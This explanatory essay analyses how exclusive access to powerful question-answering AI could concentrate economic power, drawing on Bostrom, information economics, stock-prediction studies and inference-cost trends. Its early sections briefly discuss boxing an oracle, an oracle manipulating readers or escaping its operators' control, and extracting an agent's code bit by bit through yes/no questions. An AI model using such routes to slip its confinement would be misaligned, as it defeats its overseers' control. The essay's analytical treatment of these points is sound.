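# How Unequal Access to Powerful Question-Answering AI Could Concentrate Power in a Few Firms

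## What is an oracle AI, and why would it give its owner power?

An oracle is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that people use only to answer questions, and they decide what to do with the answers. An agent, by contrast, is an AI system that takes actions itself, such as running code or making purchases. Philosophers took an interest in oracles mainly as a way to build very capable AI without letting it act directly in the world. Even if that works, an owner who gets much better answers than anyone else may be able to turn them into money, market share or political influence. This worry is known as concentration of power, in which a few people or organisations hold a growing share of economic or political control, with weaker checks on them.

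The best-known treatment of oracles is chapter 10 of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that surpass humans in general intelligence. Bostrom mostly reserves the word for a system that is superintelligent on every subject, but he also counts a pocket calculator as a narrow oracle for arithmetic and an internet search engine as a very partial one for general knowledge. The looser usage is more useful for thinking about companies, because a company doesn't need a superintelligence to profit from having better answers than its competitors.

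### Bostrom's four types

Bostrom sorts advanced AI into four types, which he calls castes. An oracle answers questions. A genie receives a high-level command, carries it out and waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world, possibly in pursuit of very long-range goals. A tool is software without goals of its own, like a spreadsheet or a flight control system but far more capable.

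These types overlap. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, observed that an oracle is either a kind of tool or a tightly constrained genie, depending on whether it pursues goals. The entry *Oracle* on Arbital, an online reference work, classifies oracles as genies. Grace also quotes an old argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that even a system that only answers questions needs goals. It has to choose what to learn and which of countless possible replies to give, and doing that well already means pursuing a goal. Bostrom has a similar doubt about tools, because a search powerful enough to find plans that no human would think of may start to plan its own work, for instance by acquiring more computers.

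### Different precautions, same power

Bostrom distinguishes the types by the precautions that suit each. Engineers can "box" an oracle, sealing it off so that it affects the world only through a narrow channel such as text on a screen. They can also try to give it modest goals, such as answering accurately while otherwise changing as little as possible. A genie is harder to box because it is designed to act, and boxing a sovereign would defeat its purpose.

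Bostrom thinks the types are equal, however, in what they make possible. The owner of a genie can use it as an oracle by commanding it only to answer questions. The owner of an oracle can ask for the easiest way to bring about some result, receive step-by-step instructions, and have people carry them out. Or the owner can ask for the source code of a genie and run it. Limiting the oracle to "yes" and "no" would not prevent the owner from getting the code. In a footnote, Bostrom imagines asking whether the first binary digit of the genie's code is a zero, then asking about the second, and so on to the end. A program a million digits long would take a million questions, which a script could easily ask.

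This argument is mostly about what an owner can eventually achieve, not how fast. Bostrom thinks the speed and convenience of letting the system act directly hardly justify giving up its confinement. Grace was less sure, because people who have to read, understand and approve each step slow everything down. She suggested that the delay might be too great for closely supervised systems to compete with more autonomous ones. A business that has a plan can still be far from carrying it out. A recipe for a new drug is of little use to someone without a laboratory, and every chemist who helps to make the drug could refuse, leak the recipe or leave for a competitor. An owner whose system only answers questions therefore depends on other people more than the owner of an agent does, at least until the owner can build an agent from one of its answers.

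### The claim about power

Bostrom writes that even an oracle that works exactly as intended would be a source of immense power and could give its operator a "decisive strategic advantage". That power might be illegitimate, and the operator might not use it for the common good. A genie would also give enormous power to whoever controls it. A sovereign could be better than either in this one respect, because its designers could build it so that no person or group has special influence over what it does. For that reason, Bostrom declines to call the oracle the safest type overall, although it is the easiest to contain.

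An earlier paper, *Thinking Inside the Box* (Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2012), also says that great power would go to the first group to build an oracle, and adds that such a prize encourages a race. A race could make oracles less safe, because a group that expects a rival to finish first has less reason to spend another six months on testing.

Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. A company with 90% of a market doesn't have one, and neither do most empires. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), from the same reading group, one reader suggested that the United States may have had one in 1945, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory, army and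 industry, and would hardly have collapsed after losing a few more cities. Grace's own comment is more relevant to companies. She said that even if the country could have dominated the world that way, any small group inside it would have found it hard to do so.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a more basic objection in the same thread. He argued that if a team with a budget of a billion dollars became 10,000 times as productive, it would produce what ten trillion dollars would buy, which is still a modest fraction of the world's output. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano also thought that governments would be more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm would be to seize everyone else's. He saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless change was fast and unexpected. If the ability to do AI research suddenly became the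 most valuable thing in the economy, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%.

The strong claim therefore assumes that the oracle is superintelligent and that nobody else catches up in time. Bostrom argues for the first assumption at length elsewhere in the book and treats the second as depending on how quickly the technology improves. A weaker claim doesn't need either assumption. It is that a firm with better answers than its rivals gains ground on them, and that if these gains accumulate, power becomes concentrated, though far short of world domination. People can check this claim against what firms do.

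### Whether it is safe, and who may ask it what

Discussions of oracles often conflate safety with access. The safety question is whether the system answers truthfully, without manipulating its readers or escaping its operators' control. The access question is who can ask it questions, about what, and who sees the answers. An engineer could completely solve the safety question without addressing access. A perfectly honest oracle controlled by one company would meet the engineer's definition of safety, but it is exactly the case Bostrom warns about.

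Bostrom points out that even an untrustworthy oracle is useful wherever an answer is hard to find but easy to check, so a firm could gain considerable power from an unsafe system. Precautions can even make access less equal, because a company that withholds a dangerous model from the public for good reasons still has the model. Accepting questions only from an authorised person doesn't solve the problem either, since that person, as Bostrom notes, might become corrupt or give in to blackmail.

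A firm can have one of three kinds of access to powerful AI. A developer builds and runs a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its staff can question the model before outsiders can, keep a stronger version for themselves, and set the terms on which others use it. A client firm uses a developer's model instead of building its own. It may have exclusive access, meaning it can use a system, or a stronger version of one, that its competitors cannot get. Otherwise it is an ordinary customer and buys what everyone else can buy.

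Suppose two battery makers both want to know which of several hundred electrolytes will survive ten years of charging. If both are ordinary customers of an oracle AI, both can get the answer, and the benefit goes to whichever has the better factory, or to the people who buy batteries. If only one has access, it can file a patent before the other has begun. Its position is still precarious, because the AI's developer can raise the price, end the arrangement, or sell the same access to the competitor next year. The developer can also freely ask the AI about electrolytes itself, though it has no battery factory.

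### How present systems compare

The leading systems of 2026 are both oracles and agents. The same model can answer a question in a chat window and work for days on a task. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which humans had already proved. Claude wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems for the proof.

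Oracles often have agents working inside them. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased research version of Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The model failed, but according to Anthropic's account it found a lesser new result along the way and wrote it up as a paper. Scientific American reported that the model tried 650 ideas that failed and handed the vetting to 60 copies of itself running as agents, while the humans did little beyond typing encouragement. The staff used the system as an oracle, by asking it a question and getting an answer, even though it was running many agents to do the research. "Oracle" therefore describes how people use a system better than it describes how the system is built.

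By November a different method had settled the hypothesis itself, in a way fairly close to the "mathematics-oracle" Bostrom imagined in 2014. That oracle accepts questions only in a formal language and instantly solves problems that would take the whole mathematical profession a century. Its users don't have to trust it, because a simple mechanical procedure can check its proofs, even those no human could have found. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard formal statement of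 the hypothesis, and several separately written programs had checked the logic. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported running all 175,187 files through Lean's own checking program without an error. A second, independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 individual definitions and results on which the main theorems depend. These checks were done before anyone could claim to understand the argument, whose written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

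The counterpart is only partial, because the answer took time and needed human guidance. Alpöge's timeline, related in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), runs from 6 October, when the rival developer OpenAI announced a result, to 16 November. Claude pulled ahead only after Alpöge had chosen the two ideas to combine and steered the work to the right setting. A large batch of results that OpenAI released in October looks more like the work of an oracle, because most of them came from a single prompt, according to a report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

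In these cases the people asking worked for the developer. OpenAI used what Scientific American calls its internal model to show that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. The earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis also ran on a model that customers could not use. Torres notes that Alpöge discussed the timing of the November announcement with Anthropic's leadership. So for at least four days, one company's employee had the answer to the most famous question in mathematics.

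A company could probably have done little with those four days. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, as Kai Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, so a secret proof would have changed few decisions. Williams adds that the skill involved may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. According to Arbital, nobody can see how to save the world with an oracle that could only report, safely, whether a statement has a proof in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics.

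But mathematics is not always so harmless. Bostrom mentions two central ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. Academics discovered them in 1976 and 1978, but cryptographers at Britain's communications security agency had known both since the early 1970s and kept them secret.

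## How much is a better answer worth to the firm that has it?

A secret proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been worth little to most companies, because it would have changed few of their decisions. Economists judge answers in the same way. The value of information is how much better a decision-maker expects to do with an answer than without it:

*value of information = expected payoff of the best choice made after the answer − expected payoff of the best choice made without it*

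An expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by how likely each one is. The firm must calculate it before hearing the answer, because that is when it decides whether to pay. If a firm's payoffs don't depend on what others know, the answer's value is never below zero, because the firm can always ignore the answer. The value is zero if the firm would make the same choice whatever the answer was.

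### A product launch

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to launch a product. Success would gain it $100m, failure would lose it $80m, and the two are equally likely. Launching without knowing which will happen is worth, on average, half of $100m minus half of $80m, or $10m. Not launching is worth nothing, so the firm launches.

Now suppose the firm can first ask an oracle whether the product will succeed, and the oracle is right 80% of the time, whether the product would succeed or fail. Half of its answers will be "success" and half "failure". After "success", the firm expects 0.8 × $100m − 0.2 × $80m = $64m from launching, so it launches. After "failure", it expects 0.2 × $100m − 0.8 × $80m = −$44m, so it doesn't launch and earns nothing. Averaging $64m and zero gives $32m. The firm already expected $10m without the oracle, so the answer adds $22m.

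The same steps give the value of a weaker oracle and of a perfect one:

| How often the oracle is right | Launching after "success" | Launching after "failure" | Expected profit with the oracle | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $28m | −$8m (stay out) | $14m | $4m |
| 80% | $64m | −$44m (stay out) | $32m | $22m |
| 100% | $100m | −$80m (stay out) | $50m | $40m |

All of this value comes from avoiding bad launches. With the 80% oracle, the firm avoids an $80m loss in 40% of cases, which is worth $32m on average. It also misses a $100m gain in 10% of cases, which costs it $10m on average.

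An oracle that is right only 55% of the time would be worth nothing to this firm. Even after hearing "failure", the firm would expect to make $1m by launching, so it would launch whatever the oracle answered. The oracle starts to have value at an accuracy of about 56%, and each further percentage point adds $0.9m. A five-point improvement in accuracy is therefore worth $4m if it starts from 55%, but nothing if it starts from 50%.

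The size of the decision matters as much as the accuracy of the answer. For a small firm with stakes a hundred times lower, which could gain $1m or lose $0.8m, the 80% answer is worth $0.22m and a perfect one $0.4m. If the oracle's owner charges $1m for the 80% answer, the large firm buys it and is still $21m better off, but the small firm wouldn't pay that much even for a perfect answer. The owner could charge the small firm less, but at any single price between $0.22m and $22m, only the large firm would buy the 80% answer.

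*Valuing Financial Data* (Farboodi, Singal and colleagues, 2024) estimates what analysts' forecasts of earnings growth are worth to different investors. If trades didn't affect prices, an investor with $250m would value the forecasts almost 300 times as much as an investor with $0.5m, mainly because the richer one can place much larger bets on them. But large purchases push prices up, which makes them less profitable. When the estimates account for this, the forecasts are worth less to everyone, and the gap between rich and poor investors is much smaller. The forecasts also generally add less for investors who already have more data of other kinds. A large firm that already knows a lot may therefore gain less from an oracle than its size suggests.

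### When one source is better for everyone

The oracles in the table are easy to rank because each has a single accuracy. Most sources make different kinds of mistakes, and a firm may mind one kind more than another. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source is better than another for every possible decision.

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines one source as more informative than another if, in any decision problem, its user can match every pattern of expected losses the other source allows. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever someone could imitate the weaker source by adding random noise to the stronger one, without knowing the truth. The 80% oracle can imitate the 60% one in this way, because reversing one in three of its answers at random makes them right exactly 60% of the time. Its owner can therefore do anything the owner of the 60% oracle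 can.

Blackwell also proved the converse for questions with two possible answers, such as success or failure. If one source is better for every decision, then adding noise to it can reproduce the other. Other mathematicians extended this result to any experiment with a finite number of outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed that restriction.

For many pairs of sources, neither passes the test against the other. A cautious oracle might recognise every product that will fail but only 60% of those that will succeed, while a hopeful one recognises every success but only 60% of failures. In the launch example, the cautious oracle adds $20m and the hopeful one $24m. If a success gained only $80m and a failure lost $100m, the cautious oracle would add $24m and the hopeful one $20m. So the AI model with the highest average score on a benchmark isn't necessarily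 the most valuable to a particular firm. A firm can be sure that one model is at least as good as another for all its decisions only if the model meets Blackwell's much stricter standard.

Blackwell's comparison concerns one person deciding alone. In a market, the payoff also depends on who else has the answer.

### Exclusive and shared answers

Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $100 or $120, with equal chances, and trades at $110. If only one trader knows which, that trader can buy if the answer is $120. If it is $100, the trader can sell short, which means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later at the lower price. Either way, the trader gains $10 a share. If everyone knows the answer, nobody will sell a $120 share for $110 or pay $110 for a $100 one. The price moves before anyone can profit, so the answer is worth nothing to any of the traders, even though it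 is just as accurate.

A product launch is only partly like this. If competitors also learn that such a product will succeed, they may launch their own, and the $100m shrinks. But a firm that learns its product will fail saves $80m no matter who else knows, so an answer that prevents waste can still be valuable when it is shared.

In *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer asked whether society gains anything when one person learns something early. He imagined a community in which everyone has 100 units of corn now and will get another 200 next year if the year is good, or 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims on next year's corn before they know whether the year will be good or bad. A claim on one unit if the year is good costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim on one unit if it is bad costs 0.5.

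Suppose people trade claims to next year's corn, some of which pay out only in a good year and others only in a bad year. Someone who alone learns that the year will be good can sell 80 worthless bad-year claims for 40 units of today's corn and use that corn to buy about 133 good-year claims. That person will have 333 units next year instead of 200, at the expense of the others. If everyone learns the news at once, prices change and each person ends up with the same 200 units as before. Each person would therefore pay to be the only one who knows, even though the community as a whole should pay nothing for the news.

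News can help the community when people can change what they produce. In a second version of the model, each person can invest one unit of corn and choose whether to get 2.5 more units if the year is good or if it is bad. At the prices above, the bad-year investment is worth more. If everyone learns that the year will be good, they all switch to the good-year investment and there is more corn to eat. But if only one person knows, that person still makes the bad-year investment, because uninformed buyers will pay more for claims on its corn, which will never exist. In this model, secret knowledge makes its owner richer without improving production, even the owner's own.

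Hirshleifer added that someone who has already traded on a secret has a reason to publish it, since the profit arrives sooner if publication moves the price. He also thought selling the secret could be even more profitable than trading on it, because the owner's wealth would no longer limit the gain. But it is hard to prove to a buyer that the secret is real, because anyone could claim to have one.

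Secrets also leak through trading. When informed traders buy, they push the price up, and others can guess that they know something. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, showed that this leads to a paradox if research is costly. If prices revealed everything, nobody would pay for research, because anyone could get the result free by looking at the price. But without research, prices would reveal nothing and the first person to do some would profit, so neither situation can last.

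In their model, the market can function because the supply of shares varies at random. Uninformed traders can't tell whether a price rose because of good news or because fewer shares were for sale, so prices reveal only part of what informed traders know, and informed traders can earn something from their research. As more people become informed, each earns less, both because prices reveal more and because fewer uninformed people are left to trade with. Usually, people keep buying information until those who buy it do no better than those who don't, after subtracting its cost.

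Better information can reduce the number of people who buy it. Grossman and Stiglitz found that as informed traders' knowledge becomes nearly perfect, the share of traders who pay for it falls towards zero. Traders this well informed bet so heavily that a few are enough to reveal the answer through the price.

The model assumes that anyone can become informed by paying the same cost, and that no trader is large enough to worry about moving the price. Exclusive access to an oracle would break both assumptions. Competitors couldn't pay to catch up, so competition wouldn't push the owner's gain down to the cost of the answer. The owner could also trade less or more slowly to avoid revealing the answer through its trades. So the model gives a reason to expect small profits from an oracle only if everyone can buy access to it.

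### Predicting share prices from headlines

Share trading is a good place to test this theory because answers quickly prove right or wrong, and researchers can see what each would have earned. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023, revised October 2025), Lopez-Lira and Tang asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4 about news headlines. Their data contained 159,137 observations of headlines about 4,123 American companies, from October 2021 to May 2024. The version of GPT-4 they used was trained on text up to September 2021, so it couldn't have remembered what happened next.

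For each headline, they asked GPT-4 to act as a financial expert and judge whether the news was good, bad or uncertain for the company's share price in the short term. They then calculated the return from buying the companies with good news and selling short those with bad news. One headline reported that the insurer Cigna had given up trying to buy its competitor Humana. A commercial news-scoring service rated it as positive for Humana, but GPT-4 answered that it was bad because Humana's shareholders had lost the chance of a takeover premium.

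GPT-4 predicted the market's first reaction very well. For overnight news, the imaginary portfolio gained on 93.3% of days and returned an average of 3.06% a day. Nobody could have earned this by reading the news, because most of the price change happened before the market opened, though Lopez-Lira and Tang note that an insider or someone with early access to the news might have. A trader who bought at the opening price and sold at the close would have gained on only 58% of days and earned an average of 0.34% a day before costs. Being early was therefore worth about nine times as much as interpreting the same headline well once everyone could read it. However, the early trader's advantage here comes from exclusive access to the news rather than to the model.

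At 0.34% a day, the strategy would have returned about 700% over the whole period before trading costs. With a cost of 0.05% for each purchase and later sale, the return falls to a little over 300%, and with a cost of 0.10% it falls to a little over 100%. At 0.20%, the strategy makes no profit. Traders with very low costs were best placed to use it, such as market makers, the firms that continually offer to buy and sell shares. The gains were also much larger on the shares of small companies, which are harder to buy in large amounts.

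Better models also produced higher returns relative to risk, which the researchers measured with the Sharpe ratio. For trades made after the market opened, the ratio was 2.97 with GPT-4 and 1.66 with its predecessor GPT-3.5, while much simpler models such as GPT-1 and GPT-2 had negative ratios. Lopez-Lira and Tang explain this with a threshold, below which a model's answers are too unreliable to make up for the risks and costs of trading. The launch example has a similar threshold at 56%. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was especially large for complicated news, such as company insiders trading their own firm's shares, and almost zero for dividend announcements.

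The returns fell as more people began to use language models. GPT-4's Sharpe ratio dropped from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. This fits the researchers' model, in which traders who act on the same answer push the price towards the right value and leave less to gain. But they call the evidence only "suggestive". The largest drop was between late 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT didn't come out until November 2022, followed by GPT-4 in March 2023. Something else must have caused much of that drop, perhaps a change in market conditions or other traders' software.

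In an undated i3-invest interview, *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*, Lopez-Lira said the basic version of the strategy had probably already stopped working, though it might do better in less efficient markets. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026), which compares several models and ways of prompting them, also suggests that asking a widely available model simple questions is not a dependable way to make money. Some combinations beat the market, but simple conversational prompts produced inconsistent returns and were barely better than chance at classifying shares.

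None of these studies tests an exclusive oracle, because anyone could pay to use GPT-4 from 2023 and the headlines were public. As the theory predicts for a shared answer, the gains were small and went mostly to people who can trade cheaply. A firm that had GPT-4 to itself in 2021 might have kept the larger early returns for some time, but only on the amount it could trade without moving prices.

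### Moving money and making something new

Share trading is an extreme case, because a trader who beats the market does so mostly at other traders' expense. Many answers are useful in a different way. Hirshleifer distinguished foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is early news of something that everyone will learn anyway, such as next year's weather or next week's share price. A discovery is something that would stay unknown unless people looked for it, such as the properties of a new alloy or a molecule that cures a disease.

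Discoveries can also redistribute wealth. Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds, in 1794, and spent years trying with little success to stop others from copying it. Hirshleifer pointed out that Whitney, as the first to know about the machine, could also have profited by buying land suited to cotton, or sites where it would be shipped, before their prices changed. The machine benefited the economy as a whole by making cotton cheaper to produce, but the changes in land prices only made some people richer and others poorer.

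The two effects needn't be similar in size. Hirshleifer gave the example of a small improvement in locomotives that leads planners to choose a different route for a railway. The improvement hardly makes transport cheaper, but the new route could make one landowner rich and ruin another. As a speculator, Whitney could have bet only what he had or could raise, and cotton prices might have moved for some unrelated reason. A large firm with an oracle would still face unrelated price movements, but it would be much less limited by how much money it could raise.

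Suppose an oracle identifies a molecule that works better than an existing drug. The new drug makes patients healthier, which is a gain even if every company learns about the molecule at the same time. The company selling the old drug loses customers and its share price falls, which is mostly a transfer of wealth. A firm with exclusive access to the oracle could profit from both by patenting the molecule and short selling its competitor's shares. It has to short the shares before the news is out, but the patent can earn money for years afterward. The firm also needs laboratories and factories to use the patent.

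How much a firm's gain concentrates power depends partly on whether the money comes from a rival or from a discovery. If two firms are equal and one takes $10m from the other by trading, the gap between them becomes $20m. If it instead earns $10m from something new without taking the other's customers, the gap is only $10m, and its own customers probably benefit too. Dollar for dollar, transfers therefore increase inequality between firms more quickly. Discoveries may still matter more in the long run, because a firm can protect them and the total it can earn from them isn't fixed.

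Competition alone won't necessarily spread these gains. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, argue that because information costs almost nothing to copy, competition pushes its price towards zero. Its producers can earn a return only if they limit access to it or already have some market power. They expect AI to worsen this problem by making it easier for everyone to extract value from public information. The profits would then go to organisations with enough scale and capital to use new information themselves, for example by manufacturing an invention while keeping part of the method secret. This argument is theoretical, and the falling returns from GPT-4 support only its first step, that an answer anyone can copy soon earns very little.

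## Can a richer firm buy better answers?

Two firms that use the same model don't necessarily get equally good answers, because a model can work on a question for a few seconds or for several days. The computing power used to produce answers, rather than to train the model, is called inference compute. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over millions of customers, but every question adds a new inference cost, so a customer with more money can buy more inference compute.

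### How extra computing improves an answer

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model reason for longer. It writes out intermediate steps before answering, so it can try an approach, notice a mistake and go back. OpenAI published a chart of how this affected the scores of its first reasoning model, o1, on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated from the chart that 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. The research group Epoch AI discusses this estimate in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). The chart's compute scale is logarithmic, so the second 30 percentage points required about ten times as much compute as the first 30.

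A customer can also ask the same question many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This gives:

*chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% with ten attempts and 87% with a hundred.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
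|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Real attempts are rarely independent, because the same model tends to make the same mistakes. Suppose it has a 4% chance per attempt of solving each problem in half of a firm's problems, and no chance on the other half. It still averages 2%, but a hundred attempts at each problem solve only 49% of them, and no number of attempts will solve more than half.

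Teams of agents can do better than separate attempts because they can divide a problem and build on each other's partial results. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of such teams. In one, larger teams did better on complex tasks, and the gains were greater on harder tasks. Several limited agents can outperform a single better one, especially if they use different models, prompts or tools. But when the agents are very alike, their outputs overlap and the gains can shrink sharply.

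### Recognising the right answer

The table's figures hold only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Otherwise, a firm that makes a hundred attempts, each with a 2% chance of being right, gets about two right answers but can't identify them, and picking one of the hundred at random is no better than asking once.

One alternative is to choose the most common answer. On a yes-or-no question that the model gets right 60% of the time, the majority of 11 independent attempts is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time, because voting favors whichever answer the model already tends to give. If the model is more likely to be right than wrong on 70% of a firm's questions, even unlimited voting will get only about 70% of them right.

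An unreliable test also limits what extra attempts can achieve. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of being right, and the test passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 20 right answers and 49 wrong ones pass, so a passing answer has only a 29% chance of being right. Making 10,000 attempts multiplies both numbers by ten, so the chance stays at 29%. A stricter test that passes only one wrong answer in a thousand would raise it to about 95%. A firm with the weaker test therefore gains far more from improving it than from paying for more attempts.

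Extra inference compute is therefore most valuable in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, and in programming, where engineers can run the code. It can also help in sciences with good experiments, although testing a battery electrolyte may take months and cost more than all the attempts that suggested it. Extra compute helps less with the product launch, because the firm can't find out whether the product will succeed without launching it, and a thousand attempts based on the same market research will probably share its errors. If the quality of that research limits the oracle to 80% accuracy, spending more on inference won't help much.

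### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026 shows how much inference compute a developer can devote to one question. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company started with several famous open problems at once. Its agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and message other agents in their group. Some groups tried to prove that the equations always behave well, while others tried to prove that they can break down.

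Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems, gave them that solution and had another AI system collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the rest. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

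Running 10,000 agents for 88 hours takes 880,000 agent-hours. This is an upper limit, because some of the agents joined partway through. A firm that could afford only 100 agents would need about a year to reach the same total, even if the work could be spread out that way.

OpenAI hasn't published an exact cost, but its executives told reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents produced about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, and about 300 billion across all the problems. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15m at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, the best model OpenAI then sold. By the same method, the Navier–Stokes tokens alone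 would cost $6.5m. The real cost could be higher or lower, because the agents ran on a stronger, unreleased model whose running costs are unknown, and the estimate leaves out the text the agents read.

The prize for solving the problem is $1m, and OpenAI doesn't intend to claim it. An answer that costs several times the prize would be a bad purchase for most firms, but OpenAI had other reasons to want it, such as showing what its next model could do.

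### What access costs

A customer can pay for AI by subscription or by the token. The table's prices for ChatGPT's Go and Plus plans come from MacRumors' *ChatGPT Introduces Lower-Priced Subscription Tier, Ads Coming Soon* (January 2026), and the Pro prices come from OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. Anthropic lists what each Claude plan includes, and AI Toolbox's *Claude Pricing* gives the prices.

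| Plan | Price per month | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | $0 | Limited use |
| ChatGPT Go | $8 | More messages than Free |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | More advanced reasoning models |
| ChatGPT Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | More usage at each price; the fastest mode only at $500 |
| Claude Free | $0 | Neither of the two strongest model families, Opus and Fable |
| Claude Pro | $20 | Opus; Fable costs extra |
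| Claude Max | $100 | Five times Pro's usage, up to half of it on Fable |
| Claude Ultra | $200 | Ten times Pro's weekly usage, up to half of it on Fable |

Businesses that build AI into their own software usually pay by the token. In November 2026, OpenAI charged $8 per million tokens that its best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reads and $40 per million that it writes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices for the model of that name. OpenAI's cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.10 and $0.50, so its best model costs 80 times as much per token. This price range has grown quickly. Earlier in 2026, a single announcement widened it from 5-to-1 to 25-to-1, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

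Speed costs extra too. OpenAI's fastest mode for GPT-6.2 Astra costs three times the standard rate, and the company has announced an increase to six times in March 2027. Customers who can wait up to eight hours for an answer get 40% off the standard rate. From March, a million tokens of output will cost $240 in the fastest mode and $24 with the longer wait. A trader who needs to react to a headline before other traders do would pay for the speed, but a chemist planning next month's experiments wouldn't need to.

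An ordinary company could afford any of these rates. Even the $500 plan costs $6,000 a year, and anyone with $40 can buy a million tokens of output from the same model that a bank uses. But the bank can afford more tokens. A small firm that spends $500 on output from GPT-6.2 Astra gets 12.5 million tokens, while OpenAI's agents used about ten thousand times as many on Navier–Stokes.

### Why the best answers stay expensive while prices fall

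The price of a fixed level of capability is falling fast. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it falls 13-fold a year, which would cut the price of a $1,000 answer to $77 in twelve months. Its February estimate had been "very roughly" 5 to 10 times a year. For example, in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 could do as well with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell to about a third.

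*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study, estimates how the cost of running a whole test changed between April 2024 and November 2025 among models with the same score. It calculates each model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens the model used by the lowest price per token. The cost fell about fivefold a year on graduate-level science questions and about twelvefold a year on competition mathematics. For fixing software bugs, the study had only 13 suitable data points, too few to rule out that the cost hadn't fallen.

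Over the same period, the cost of running the top-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This second estimate is less certain, because only five to seven models held the record on each test. The two trends are compatible. If the price of inference falls tenfold while the next improvement takes 100 times as much inference, the new best result costs ten times as much as the old one. On the science questions, about half the measured progress coincided with higher spending.

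Firms can see the same thing in their bills. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than its predecessor, but CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, reports that independent tests found the model's cost per task had roughly doubled at the highest effort setting. If so, the model was using about two and a half times as many tokens per task. Even a company as large as Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months, after an AI coding tool spread to 5,000 of its engineers, according to the business school IMD (2026).

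Prices for a class of model fall more slowly than prices for a fixed capability, because each new model in the class is better than the last. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices took 1.10 years to halve for the cheapest models and 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. A customer who always buys the latest mid-priced model therefore saves much less than one who is content with last year's quality.

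According to Epoch AI, the fastest estimates may overstate how quickly prices are falling, because developers often make cheap models by distillation, which means training them on a stronger model's outputs. Such models do especially well on standard tests but tend to be less reliable elsewhere, so the price of a given test score may fall faster than the price of equally good work.

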